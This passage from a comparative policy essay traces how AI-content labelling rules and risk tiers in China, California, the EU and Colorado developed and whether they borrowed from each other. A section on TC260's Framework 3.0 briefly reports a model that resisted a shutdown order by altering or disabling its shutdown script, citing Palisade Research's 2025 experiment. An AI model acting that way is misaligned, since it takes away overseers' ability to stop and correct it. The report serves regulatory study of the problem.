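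The best-documented route from foreign bills to Chinese drafters is through Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for AI-generated media and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. A substantial section described American and European bills on deepfakes. Chinese state media had never used "deep synthesis" before the report, and the CAC adopted the term in its draft rules of January 2022. The CAC also adopted a scope as wide as Tencent's, so rules prompted by face swaps also covered generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired on Tencent.

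The drafters therefore probably had access to a Chinese summary of foreign bills, but it is harder to say what they took from it. The deep synthesis rules, which the CAC signed with two ministries in November 2022, require a hidden technical mark on all generated or edited content and a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public. Clarke's bill also combined a hidden mark with a visible one, but it required both on the same deepfakes, whereas the Chinese rules require the hidden mark more widely than the label. Sheehan, who traced the new term back to Tencent, does not trace the pair of marks to any foreign bill. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who worries that people will crop out a caption may well think of adding a hidden mark too.

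### When hidden marks became law

| Date | Where | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | China | Audiovisual rules require a conspicuous label on fake audio and video |
| April 2021 | EU | Commission proposes that people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it |
| January 2022 | China | CAC publishes the deep synthesis draft, with hidden and open marks |
| January 2023 | China | Deep synthesis rules take effect |
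| July 2023 | US | Seven AI companies promise the White House watermarks or provenance data |
| August 2023 | China | TC260 publishes a guide to labelling generated content |
| December 2023 | EU | Negotiators agree on the AI Act, including machine-readable marks |
| January 2024 | California | Senator Josh Becker introduces SB 942 |
| September 2024 | China, California | CAC publishes the draft Labeling Measures; governor signs SB 942 |
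| March 2025 | China | CAC issues the final measures and a mandatory standard |
| September 2025 | China | Measures and standard take effect |
| October 2025 | California | Governor signs AB 853, which amends SB 942 |
| August 2026 | EU, California | Most of the EU's transparency duties and SB 942 begin to apply |

The EU proposed open labels for AI-generated content before hidden ones. The Commission's 2021 proposal required only that users of AI systems disclose deepfakes. During the 2023 negotiations, EU legislators added a separate duty for companies that provide generators. Article 50 of the final Act requires them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the content as artificial.

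China's deep synthesis rules had required a technical mark since January 2023, early enough for EU legislators to have copied it, but they had closer models. The White House commitments of July 2023 included watermarks or provenance data, and in October the G7, whose meetings the Commission attends, asked AI developers for the same in a code of conduct. By then, governments and companies that had little to do with Chinese rules were treating hidden marks as a standard remedy.

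Article 50 does not specify what the hidden mark must contain. A voluntary code of practice is meant to do that. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine metadata with an imperceptible watermark. According to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026), most of the Article 50 duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments gave providers of generators already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable marks.

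### How the Chinese labels work

China's Labeling Measures cover services of any size that generate content for the public. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published the text in *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* and translated the accompanying standard in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Together, the Measures and the standard give the most exact instructions of the three schemes.

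A service must add an "explicit" label, one that people can perceive, if its output could confuse the public. On an image, the text must sit at an edge or corner, and its height must be at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side. On a video, the label must appear on the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds. An audio file may carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Written text can carry a small raised "AI".

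The "implicit" label goes into the metadata of every generated file, in a field whose name includes "AIGC". It is a short string with seven values:

1. a code showing whether the content is AI-generated (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3);
2. the name or code of the service that generated it;
3. a unique number that the service assigns to the content;
4. a space the service can use for security data, for example to show that nobody has altered the file;
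5. the name or code of the platform that distributed it;
6. the platform's own number for the content;
7. a second space for security data.

The CAC encourages watermarks but does not require them. In its answers to reporters, it said that hidden labels in text and watermarks in multimedia files were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Users can ask a service for a copy without the visible label. The service must then make them accept responsibility for labelling it, and must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

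Most of this has Chinese precedents. Article 4 of the measures refers to Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules for the cases that need a visible label, and Article 5 refers to Article 16 for the hidden one. TC260's guide of August 2023 had already distinguished explicit from implicit watermarks and specified that the hidden one should include the provider's name. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, explained in an article that the designers of the small raised "AI" had in mind the "TM" sign on trademarks and the "CCC" mark that China puts on certified products. The article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

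### Where California's law came from

According to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*, Becker introduced his bill on 17 January 2024, eight months before the CAC published its draft. The March 2024 version also required two marks, a visible disclosure and an "imperceptible" one. It would have set up a public registry of generative AI providers, run by the state technology department, with links to their detection tools.

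In their analysis for the April hearing, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that the bill "largely models" the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal bill by Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy. They also quoted at length from the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved the month before. But they used those passages, on machine-readable marks and deepfakes, as evidence that other legislators shared the concern.

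SB 942's most unusual requirement is that each provider must offer a free public tool for checking whether its own system made a given image, video or recording. The staff analysis points to a likely source for this too, the White House commitments of July 2023, in which American AI companies promised tools or programming interfaces "to determine if a particular piece of content was created with their system". Under the commitments, the mark did not need to identify the user, and SB 942 similarly bars the detection tool from revealing personal information. The staff called the promise of detection tools the most relevant of the commitments, though they did not say that Becker had copied it.

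In June 2024 an Assembly committee rewrote much of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) shows the old and new wording side by side. "Visible" became "manifest", and "imperceptible" became "latent". The amended bill dropped the registry and required providers to offer a manifest label, which users could decline. Staff noted that the bill excluded text because hidden marks in text were not yet feasible at scale.

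The rewritten bill also redefined AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Senate staff had recommended this wording after comparing definitions from national and international bodies. Like the AI Act's definition, it closely follows the OECD's.

### The two schemes side by side

| | China | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Any public service that generates content | Providers with over 1 million monthly users or visitors | Providers of systems that generate synthetic content |
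| Content | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video |
| Open label | "Explicit": the default where content could mislead | "Manifest": the user decides | Whoever uses the system must disclose deepfakes and some published text |
| Hidden mark | "Implicit": status code, provider, content number, platform | "Latent": provider, system and version, date and time, unique identifier | Contents not specified |
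| Form of the hidden mark | A fixed metadata field; watermark optional | Any form consistent with industry standards | Any form that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable |
| Detection tool | None required of providers | Free public tool from each provider | Not specified in the Act |

The histories of the Californian and Chinese terms do not support the idea that either pair was translated from the other, despite their similarity. California's SB 942 first used "visible" and "imperceptible", which a committee changed to "manifest" and "latent". Chinese standards writers were using "explicit" and "implicit" by August 2023, before SB 942 existed.

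The hidden marks in California's and China's rules both include the provider's name and a unique number. A mark meant to show where a file came from would hardly work without them. The other elements differ. California requires the system's version and the time of creation, and China's standard has no field for either. China's mark also records the platform that distributed the file, which California's does not. No unusual number or phrase appears in both.

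Both governments also chose not to require watermarks, for similar reasons. Assembly staff in California observed that the bill "very carefully avoids" the word so that providers could choose another method. The CAC had heard that watermarks were hard for smaller companies. Independent convergence explains this well, because both governments faced the same technical limits.

The marks also serve different purposes. Under Article 12 of the Chinese measures, providers are to share labelling information to help the authorities fight crime, and the CAC wants labels to show who generated a piece of content. The Californian bill separated data about the system from data that could identify a person, and barred providers' detection tools from showing or keeping the personal data. Either side would have had to reverse much of the purpose of the other's hidden mark in order to copy it.

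### What platforms must check

China's measures and AB 853 both go beyond the companies that generate content and give duties to the platforms where people see it. Under Article 6 of the Chinese measures, a platform that receives an upload works through a sequence of checks:

1. It reads the file's metadata. If the implicit label is there, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
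2. If there is no implicit label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform warns viewers that it may be.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it warns viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

In each case the platform adds its own name and a number to the metadata. It must also give users a way to label what they post and remind them to declare AI-generated content. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and check the labelling materials if they do.

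AB 853 is narrower. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), it covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users. From January 2027, these services must detect whether a file carries provenance data in a widely adopted format, show users what the data reveals about the content's origin, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly remove the data. The law does not require platforms to look for unmarked fakes or question the people who upload them. Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host a generator that fails to add the required marks, which is the closest Californian counterpart to China's duty on app stores.

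An earlier Californian bill, AB 3211, came much closer to the Chinese rules but never became law. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who later wrote AB 853, introduced it in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes that spring's version, which would have required platforms to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find fakes without watermarks. If a user was unsure, the platform would have labelled the content "possibly synthetic". The bill would also have banned tools for removing watermarks. By June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the bill would have required platforms to label content they could not trace as "unknown provenance".

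All of this was public months before the CAC's draft of September 2024, which makes AB 3211 the best candidate for Chinese borrowing from California. Each shared element has another explanation, though:

- Platform labels: China's 2019 audiovisual rules and 2021 recommendation algorithm rules already required services to label unmarked fakes before passing them on.
- User declarations: the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lists prominent marks on deepfakes, and a simple way for users to flag them, among the measures that very large platforms can take against risks.
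- Removal tools: the deep synthesis rules already banned removing the marks, and copyright law in both China and the United States has long banned supplying tools that defeat technical protection.
- Degrees of certainty: the Chinese warning that content "may be" AI-generated applies when a user says that it is, whereas "possibly synthetic" was for users who did not know.

Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, recalled that the drafters gave considerable attention to uploads that should carry a label but lack one. They seem to have worked on the problem themselves, though they could also have read how others had approached it.

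AB 853's platform duties can be explained without a Chinese source, because they are a weaker version of those in AB 3211. The same advocacy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, sponsored both bills. From 2028, AB 853 also requires makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users attach provenance data to what they record, and to embed it by default. China's measures require labels only on generated content and have no equivalent duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes the state's approach as a three-step plan: label generated content as fake, label much real content as real, and show the labels online.

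China now has the first results from a national scheme. In February 2026 Yu reported that the main Chinese AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in four months, and that the main platforms had added warnings to more than 220 million. In an official survey, 76.4 per cent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 per cent thought they helped. The figures show that companies complied, but not whether fewer people were deceived. They would still be useful to Californian officials before the platform duties begin, and using them would count as learning rather than imitation.

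### Why California and the EU started on the same day

California's SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853 delayed it to 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's general application date. The legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), lists the delay "to align with the AI EU Act" among the Senate's changes.

The public staff explanation of AB 853, which credits Brussels for the 2 August start date, is the plainest admission of foreign influence in the history of these laws. The date would be strong evidence even without the explanation, since 2 August is an unusual day for a Californian statute to begin. This technically counts as borrowing, but the drafters took only the timetable, which lets companies prepare for both laws at once. The content of the labels had been in the statute since 2024, and AB 853 did not rewrite it to match Article 50.

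### Foreign law in the Chinese explanations

Chinese officials and scholars explained the Labeling Measures in several articles, which differ in how much they mention other countries. Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, wrote in 2025 that labelling had become an international norm, and listed the AI Act, an Australian government policy paper, two American bills and a British one. Zhang made the same case in an article translated by Geopolitechs, whose examples included a UN resolution of March 2024, an American technical report on synthetic content, Singapore's generative AI framework and the AI Act.

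These lists prove that people close to the drafting knew of foreign texts, but they are poor evidence that the drafters used them. Every text on Zhang's list dates from March 2024 or later, more than a year after the deep synthesis rules made hidden and open marks compulsory in China. The lists also rest on a loose definition of "norm". The British bill had received only its first reading, a formality without debate, and the AI Act's labelling duties would not apply until August 2026. When the Labeling Measures came out, nothing on Jin's list yet obliged a company to label anything.

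Both lists also leave out SB 942, which the governor had signed six months earlier and which resembled the Chinese scheme more closely than anything they include. A drafter listing the scheme's sources would probably have mentioned it, but the EU, the UN and national governments are better examples than an American state for showing that other governments also favour labels. Zhang also claims that China was the first country to require such labels in a ministerial regulation, which is consistent with citing foreign support if the purpose is to show that China led and that other governments agree.

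Yu's article of February 2026 opens with Alan Turing, the British scientist who proposed a test for telling machines from people, and with a remark that many countries now agree on labelling. The rest covers only China. Yu traces the system from the 2021 recommendation algorithm rules through the deep synthesis and generative AI rules to the Labeling Measures, and credits Chinese legal experts, engineers and platforms with the design. The measures' references to earlier Chinese rules support most of this account. But Yu omits Tencent's part in naming the field and the 2019 audiovisual rules, which required labels two years before Yu's starting point. The article is incomplete even on Chinese sources, so its omission of foreign ones is weak evidence that there were none.

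The speakers' aims had changed as well. In 2025 the CAC was about to impose a new cost on companies, and foreign precedents made it look normal. By 2026 it had a working system, which Yu wanted to present abroad as a Chinese contribution to AI governance. Each article therefore tends to emphasise what was useful at the time, which may not match what the drafters did.

### Whether anyone cites China's labels

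In October 2024 China notified the draft labelling standard to the World Trade Organization (G/TBT/N/CHN/1921), which opened it to foreign comment. A foreign comment that matched a later change in the standard would be good evidence of outside influence. The CAC's published account of the drafting mentions research, public consultation and several rounds of technical trials, and Yu's mentions Chinese experts and pilot tests with platforms. Neither account mentions a foreign government.

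There is less sign of influence in the other direction. The staff analyses for SB 942 and AB 853 discuss the AI Act, federal bills, the White House commitments and a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong, but not China's labelling rules. Even the final analysis of AB 853, from September 2025, does not mention China's platform checks, which had come into force days earlier. One supporter correctly described SB 942 as "first-in-the-nation". Because California's records are open, the omission is some evidence against Chinese influence, though legislators had little to gain from citing Beijing.

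The AI Act's recital on marking lists techniques and cites no foreign law, but EU statutes normally cite none, so this proves little. The Commission's papers on the code of practice are more useful. The first draft proposed a temporary icon made of the letters "AI", or their equivalent in other languages, which resembles China's raised "AI" of nine months earlier. The abbreviation is already in common use, so the resemblance doesn't show copying. Borrowing would be hard to deny if a European or American rule included one of the Chinese standard's more distinctive details, such as the Morse rhythm or the 5 per cent rule for caption height.

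### C2PA as a possible common source

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a technical standard for recording where a file came from. China, the EU and the US could all have drawn on this standard.

Under the C2PA standard, the camera or program that makes a file attaches a record of how it was made, a digital fingerprint of the content, and a cryptographic signature. A program that later edits the file can add a new signed record that points back to the previous one. A viewer can then follow the file's history and see whether anyone has altered it without recording the change.

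China's standard allows only one copy of the hidden label in a file. Yu explains that the label keeps information about only the last platform, because storing and processing a full chain would burden platforms too much. A signature is optional and goes in the fields for security data. The only other document the standard cites as binding is China's encoding standard for Chinese characters. The Chinese drafters may have known of C2PA, but they did not build on its format, and they chose not to record a file's full history, which is C2PA's main feature.

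C2PA matters more in California, although the law does not name it. SB 942 requires latent marks to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, and AB 853 refers platforms to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. In April 2024, Senate staff noted that OpenAI had announced it would add C2PA metadata to ChatGPT's images. Industry opponents of AB 853 argued that the state should wait for C2PA, which they said was still developing. Truepic, a founding member of the C2PA coalition, supported the bill. The Consumer Technology Association, another opponent, promoted a competing standard of its own.

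California left room for an industry standard to fill in the technical detail. Even its vocabulary differs from C2PA's. In C2PA, a "manifest" is the record attached to the file, almost the opposite of the visible "manifest disclosure" in SB 942. The EU's AI Act also leaves the choice of method open, listing watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints as possibilities. A company could use C2PA records towards compliance in both places, which may make the marks in European and Californian files more alike than the two laws are. It would still have to write a separate "AIGC" field for China. Yu lists mutual recognition of implicit labels between platforms as a task for the next stage of the Chinese system, but doesn't mention any foreign format.

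## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act and in China

Risk tiers determine how many duties a company has. Jelinek's claim that China and the EU are converging depends largely on these tiers, because both governments now grade AI by the harm it could do. Chinese officials call this "classified and graded" management, and in July 2026 TC260 proposed five levels for AI applications. The phrase is older than the AI Act, so the general likeness is weak evidence that China borrowed the idea from the EU. The comparison has to cover how each side draws its levels, who assigns them and what duties each level carries.

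### The four EU tiers

The Commission presents the AI Act as a pyramid. The top tier contains the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring, indiscriminately scraping photos to build face databases, and reading emotions at work or in schools. The next tier contains high-risk systems, which a company may sell only if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

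The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The system may be part of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to inspect, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

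The third tier covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50, and the bottom tier covers everything else, such as spam filters, for which the Act requires almost nothing. This pyramid simplifies the law, because the tiers overlap. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants has to meet both the high-risk and the transparency duties. General-purpose models also have separate rules, which depend partly on the models' size. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties.

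### Where the EU tiers came from

In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, proposed a five-level pyramid for algorithmic systems. Systems at the lowest level would need no special measures. The second level would bring transparency duties and published risk assessments, the third could require official approval, and the fourth could let regulators monitor a system continuously through a live connection. Systems at the fifth level would be fully or partially banned.

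The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 mentions this pyramid as a sign that member states might each make their own rules, so Commission staff knew of it. They did not adopt it at first. The White Paper had only two categories, and AI counted as high-risk if both the sector and the particular use were risky. Software for scheduling hospital appointments would therefore not count as high-risk, even though healthcare is a risky sector. In its reply to the consultation, the German government asked for more risk levels.

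The April 2021 proposal moved towards the German design by adding bans at the top and transparency duties in the middle, though it left out the live monitoring. The bans had another European source in the EU expert group's June 2019 recommendation that governments prohibit the mass scoring of individuals. Many commentators read the ban on social scoring as a response to China's social credit system. If they are right, a Chinese practice influenced the top tier as an example to avoid.

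The high-risk tier works like EU product safety law. Under a system that took its current form in 2008, legislators set general requirements, standards bodies fill in the details, and the manufacturer assesses its product and adds the CE mark. EU law already sorted medical devices into four risk classes. The impact assessment for the 2021 proposal compared a voluntary label, sector-by-sector laws, general rules for high-risk AI only, and general rules for all AI. The Commission chose rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes for the rest, which it judged most proportionate to the risk.

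Graded schemes also existed outside Europe. In 2019, for example, Canada sorted the federal government's automated decision systems into four impact levels. But most of the EU design comes from the German pyramid and product law, and the White Paper documents the German link. A Chinese scheme would suggest EU influence if it included the AI Act's list of banned practices, the eight areas of Annex III or the manufacturer's self-assessment before sale.

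### China's own grades

China was grading computer systems by potential harm long before the AI Act. In 1994 the State Council ordered graded protection for them, and in 2007 four agencies defined five levels. These range from systems whose failure could harm only the interests of citizens and organisations to systems whose failure could do especially grave damage to national security. Operators at level two or above must file with the police, and outside testers examine level-three systems every year. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave the scheme a statutory basis.

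The Data Security Law extended the idea to data. Article 21 grades data by their importance to economic and social development, and by the harm that tampering, leaks or misuse would do to national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights. The legislature published the first draft with this approach in July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

The phrase then appeared in the AI rules. Article 23 of the recommendation algorithm rules requires the CAC and other agencies to manage providers by grade, based on their power to sway or mobilise the public, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm intervenes in users' behaviour. Article 3 of the generative AI measures of July 2023 provides for "classified and graded" supervision, and Article 16 requires ministries to write the detailed rules. Neither provision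 was in the April 2023 draft. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act between the draft and the final measures, so EU influence on the timing is possible, but it is not needed to explain the wording, which the CAC had already used in 2021.

By October 2023, China was using the phrase "classified and graded management" in its diplomacy. Guo and Feng (2026), in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, an article on AI in schools, quote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for such management and for a system of testing by risk level.

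None of these texts defines the grades for AI. In practice, the binding rules still distinguish systems mainly by the registry's test of influence over public opinion. Guo and Feng still list missing standards among the obstacles to managing AI in schools. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, a Chinese law article on tiered governance, describes the concept as taking shape but the actual rules as missing. Binding Chinese law therefore shares with the AI Act only the general idea of risk tiers, which has a clear Chinese predecessor.

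### Two academic drafts

Academics have gone further than the ministries. In August 2023 a team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a model AI law. It would create a national AI authority to maintain a "negative list" of AI products and services. Providers could offer AI on the list once they had a licence, and would only have to file for other AI.

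The model law resembles the EU's approach in singling out some AI for heavier control, but the EU does not require providers of high-risk AI to get a government licence. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system, declares that it complies and registers it. The negative list has a closer precedent in China, where the Shanghai free-trade zone adopted one in 2013 for industries that were closed or restricted to foreign investors.

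Seven experts, including Zhang Linghan, published a rival draft AI law on 16 March 2024, three days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Six taught at Chinese universities and the seventh worked for a research institute under the industry ministry. In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, and this later draft as flexible and tiered. The draft, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), requires licences only where other laws already do. It reserves its heaviest duties for "critical AI", which covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size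 or scale of use.

| | Scholars' draft | AI Act | Older Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for grading | Importance to economic and social development; harm to national security, the public interest or lawful rights (Article 61) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, judged mainly by intended purpose | Data Security Law: the same two tests, for data |
| Who assigns the tier | The authorities identify critical AI and notify the provider (Articles 53 and 62) | The provider classifies its own system | The authorities identify critical infrastructure and notify the operator |
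| Regular checks | At least one risk assessment a year (Article 54) | Assessment before sale, and again after a substantial change | At least one assessment a year for critical infrastructure |
| Keeping records | Risk assessments for at least three years (Article 42) | Technical documentation for ten years | PIPL: impact assessments for at least three years |
| Mergers and closures | Report them to the authorities (Article 57) | No matching duty for high-risk AI | The same duty for critical infrastructure |

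The closest matches are all in the right-hand column. Article 61 applies the grading formula of the Data Security Law to AI. The chapter on critical AI closely follows China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, including the requirements to have a specialised security department and to plan, build and operate protective measures alongside the system itself. These parallels are strong evidence that the drafters worked from a Chinese model. The three-year period for keeping records is an arbitrary number that could have shown borrowing from the EU, but it matches the PIPL.

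EU influence is more plausible elsewhere in the draft. Its criteria for foundation models (computing power, parameters and scale of use) overlap with those EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 for imposing extra duties on the largest general-purpose models. Article 35 lets people who are significantly affected by an AI decision ask for an explanation, refuse a decision made by AI alone, and have the decision made again with human participation. The PIPL already contained the first two rights but not the third, which may draw on the GDPR's right to obtain human intervention.

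The definition of AI is another possible link. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese legal scholars broadly accept the OECD's definition, and they point to these two drafts in particular, so the OECD is a likely common source here too.

The scholars' draft also departs from the EU tiers. Its provisions on grading and critical AI ban nothing outright. This was probably deliberate, since experts writing in March 2024 almost certainly knew of the EU's bans. The provisions also contain no fixed list like Annex III, and they leave the authorities to write the grades and adjust them as technology changes. Article 42 requires every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product, while the AI Act leaves most systems alone.

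Other Chinese scholars wanted China to borrow more from the EU. The law article on tiered governance praises the EU for matching heavier duties to higher risks, and recommends that China learn from this in a dedicated AI law. Chinese academics were discussing EU ideas, and some of those ideas probably reached the drafts. But the scholars' draft takes its main structure from Chinese cybersecurity law, and the model law relies on Chinese-style licensing.

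### The legislature's answer

An official reply came in spring 2025 from Zhou Guangquan, dean of Tsinghua University's law school and a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), Zhou told a forum in Beijing that the legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but did not see a comprehensive law as urgent. Zhou also indicated reluctance to draw on the AI Act's risk-based approach.

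Zhou's committee reviews draft laws, so the remark carries weight, though it was made in a speech and was not a decision. It shows that senior legislators knew the EU model and had doubts about it. Only weeks earlier, people close to the Labeling Measures had cited the same Act to support a rule that officials had already chosen. The Act was less welcome as a model for rules they had not already chosen.

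The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed an AI law among the bills in preparation. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, reported in July 2026 that the law had dropped off the 2025 agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger risk monitoring and assessment, but it has no risk tiers. China therefore has no general AI law into which legislators could have copied the EU's tiers.

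This also limited what the academics could achieve. Geopolitechs judged in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (September 2025) that much of the academic debate had little influence on policy, and that the CAC was staying involved through TC260's technical documents.

### TC260's five levels

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework describes risks and recommends countermeasures, but it is not binding. Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, as LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* records, without setting out any levels. Version 2.0, in September 2025, graded risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five results as low, moderate,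 considerable, major and extremely serious. (SESEC is a project through which European standards bodies follow Chinese standardisation.)

The names of TC260's five risk levels suggest that they come from Chinese emergency planning, though the German pyramid also has five levels. The Emergency Response Law of 2007 sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades, roughly "general", "relatively serious", "major" and "extraordinarily major" in English. The national plan for cybersecurity incidents uses the same four. TC260's top four levels have the same Chinese names, and only "low" is new. Emergency grades apply to events that have already done some harm, so a scale for possible harm would need a level below them.

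The drafters' background fits this origin. According to the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre organised the work. The centre's staff routinely use the four incident grades.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that ten days after TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework, it asked for organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. They compare the framework's legal status to that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but they expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. The draft standard appeared on 15 July 2026. It would be a recommended standard, but China Briefing notes that regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws.

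Under the draft, a developer or operator would grade an application in two steps:

1. Classify the application by its setting (such as finance or healthcare), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its capabilities.
2. Assess how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assign one of the five levels. Where the results differ, the highest level applies.

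The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but the obvious common source is a guide that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for writers of safety standards. The Act's definition matches the guide's almost word for word. The rule that the highest level prevails has a Chinese precedent in TC260's own 2024 standard for grading data.

The two systems could also grade the same product differently. Suppose a company runs a very capable general chatbot with 100 million users and does not offer it for any purpose in Annex III. Under the AI Act, the chatbot would have transparency duties and its underlying model would come under separate rules, but the chatbot would not be high-risk. The Chinese framework counts capability and scale directly, so the same chatbot could receive a high grade. China's 2021 recommendation algorithm rules already used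 user numbers as a grading criterion.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names an institute of cyberspace studies and a CAC technical centre among the bodies that worked on it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three grading factors and tells regulators to match countermeasures to the grade. In the Chinese text, a three-page appendix covers grading principles and a new nine-page one covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) lists matching measures to risk levels among the points that the new version stresses more than its predecessors.

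Foreign influence is easier to find in the framework's account of the dangers. Version 3.0 describes a model that was ordered to shut down but kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Palisade Research, an American group, had published an experiment with the same result in 2025, using OpenAI's o3 model. The framework cites only "industry" reports. As with deepfakes, Chinese drafters seem to have learned about the problem partly from American research and then used Chinese administrative tools to address it.

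Version 3.0 of the framework recommends a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies can test new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. This idea came from abroad, but not from the AI Act. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016, and China's central bank had been running similar trials for financial technology since about 2020. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, but Chinese drafters did not need it to learn of the idea.

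China's method of checking grades also looks partly like the EU's. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state television that evaluation combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. EU product law combines the same three elements, but so do many inspection systems, including China's graded protection of computer networks.

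TC260's levels therefore derive more from China's incident grades and data standards than from the EU's tiers, and they can be explained without any distinctive element of the EU design, such as a banned category or the Annex III list. The levels could still acquire legal force. In a state television interview republished in Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies, although it is not mandatory. According to China Briefing, a finished grading standard could lead to stricter filing, assessment or licensing for the higher levels.

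If that happens, companies may bring the two systems closer in practice. China Briefing suggests that multinationals could reuse the risk registers, impact assessments and monitoring systems they built for the AI Act. It warns them not to assume that the results are equivalent, because the Chinese draft also covers ethical risks and risks to people's thinking, and Chinese law has its own content controls.

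## High-risk AI rules in Colorado and other US states

China's legislature held back from copying the EU's rules on high-risk AI, but Colorado's copied parts of them almost word for word. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024, four weeks after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, four days before the Council gave the Act its final approval. The law would have placed duties on companies that develop or use AI to help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

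According to a 2022 forecast, any American copying of EU AI rules would start in the states. Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, reported for the news service MLex that Rodriguez described the thinking behind the bill as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". The remark shows that the sponsor knew of the EU law and treated it as a precedent. It doesn't show that anyone used the EU text, and Rodriguez made it in an online discussion among lawmakers who valued the European link, so the bill itself is better evidence.

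### Wording from the AI Act

The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), closely follows the AI Act in at least five places:

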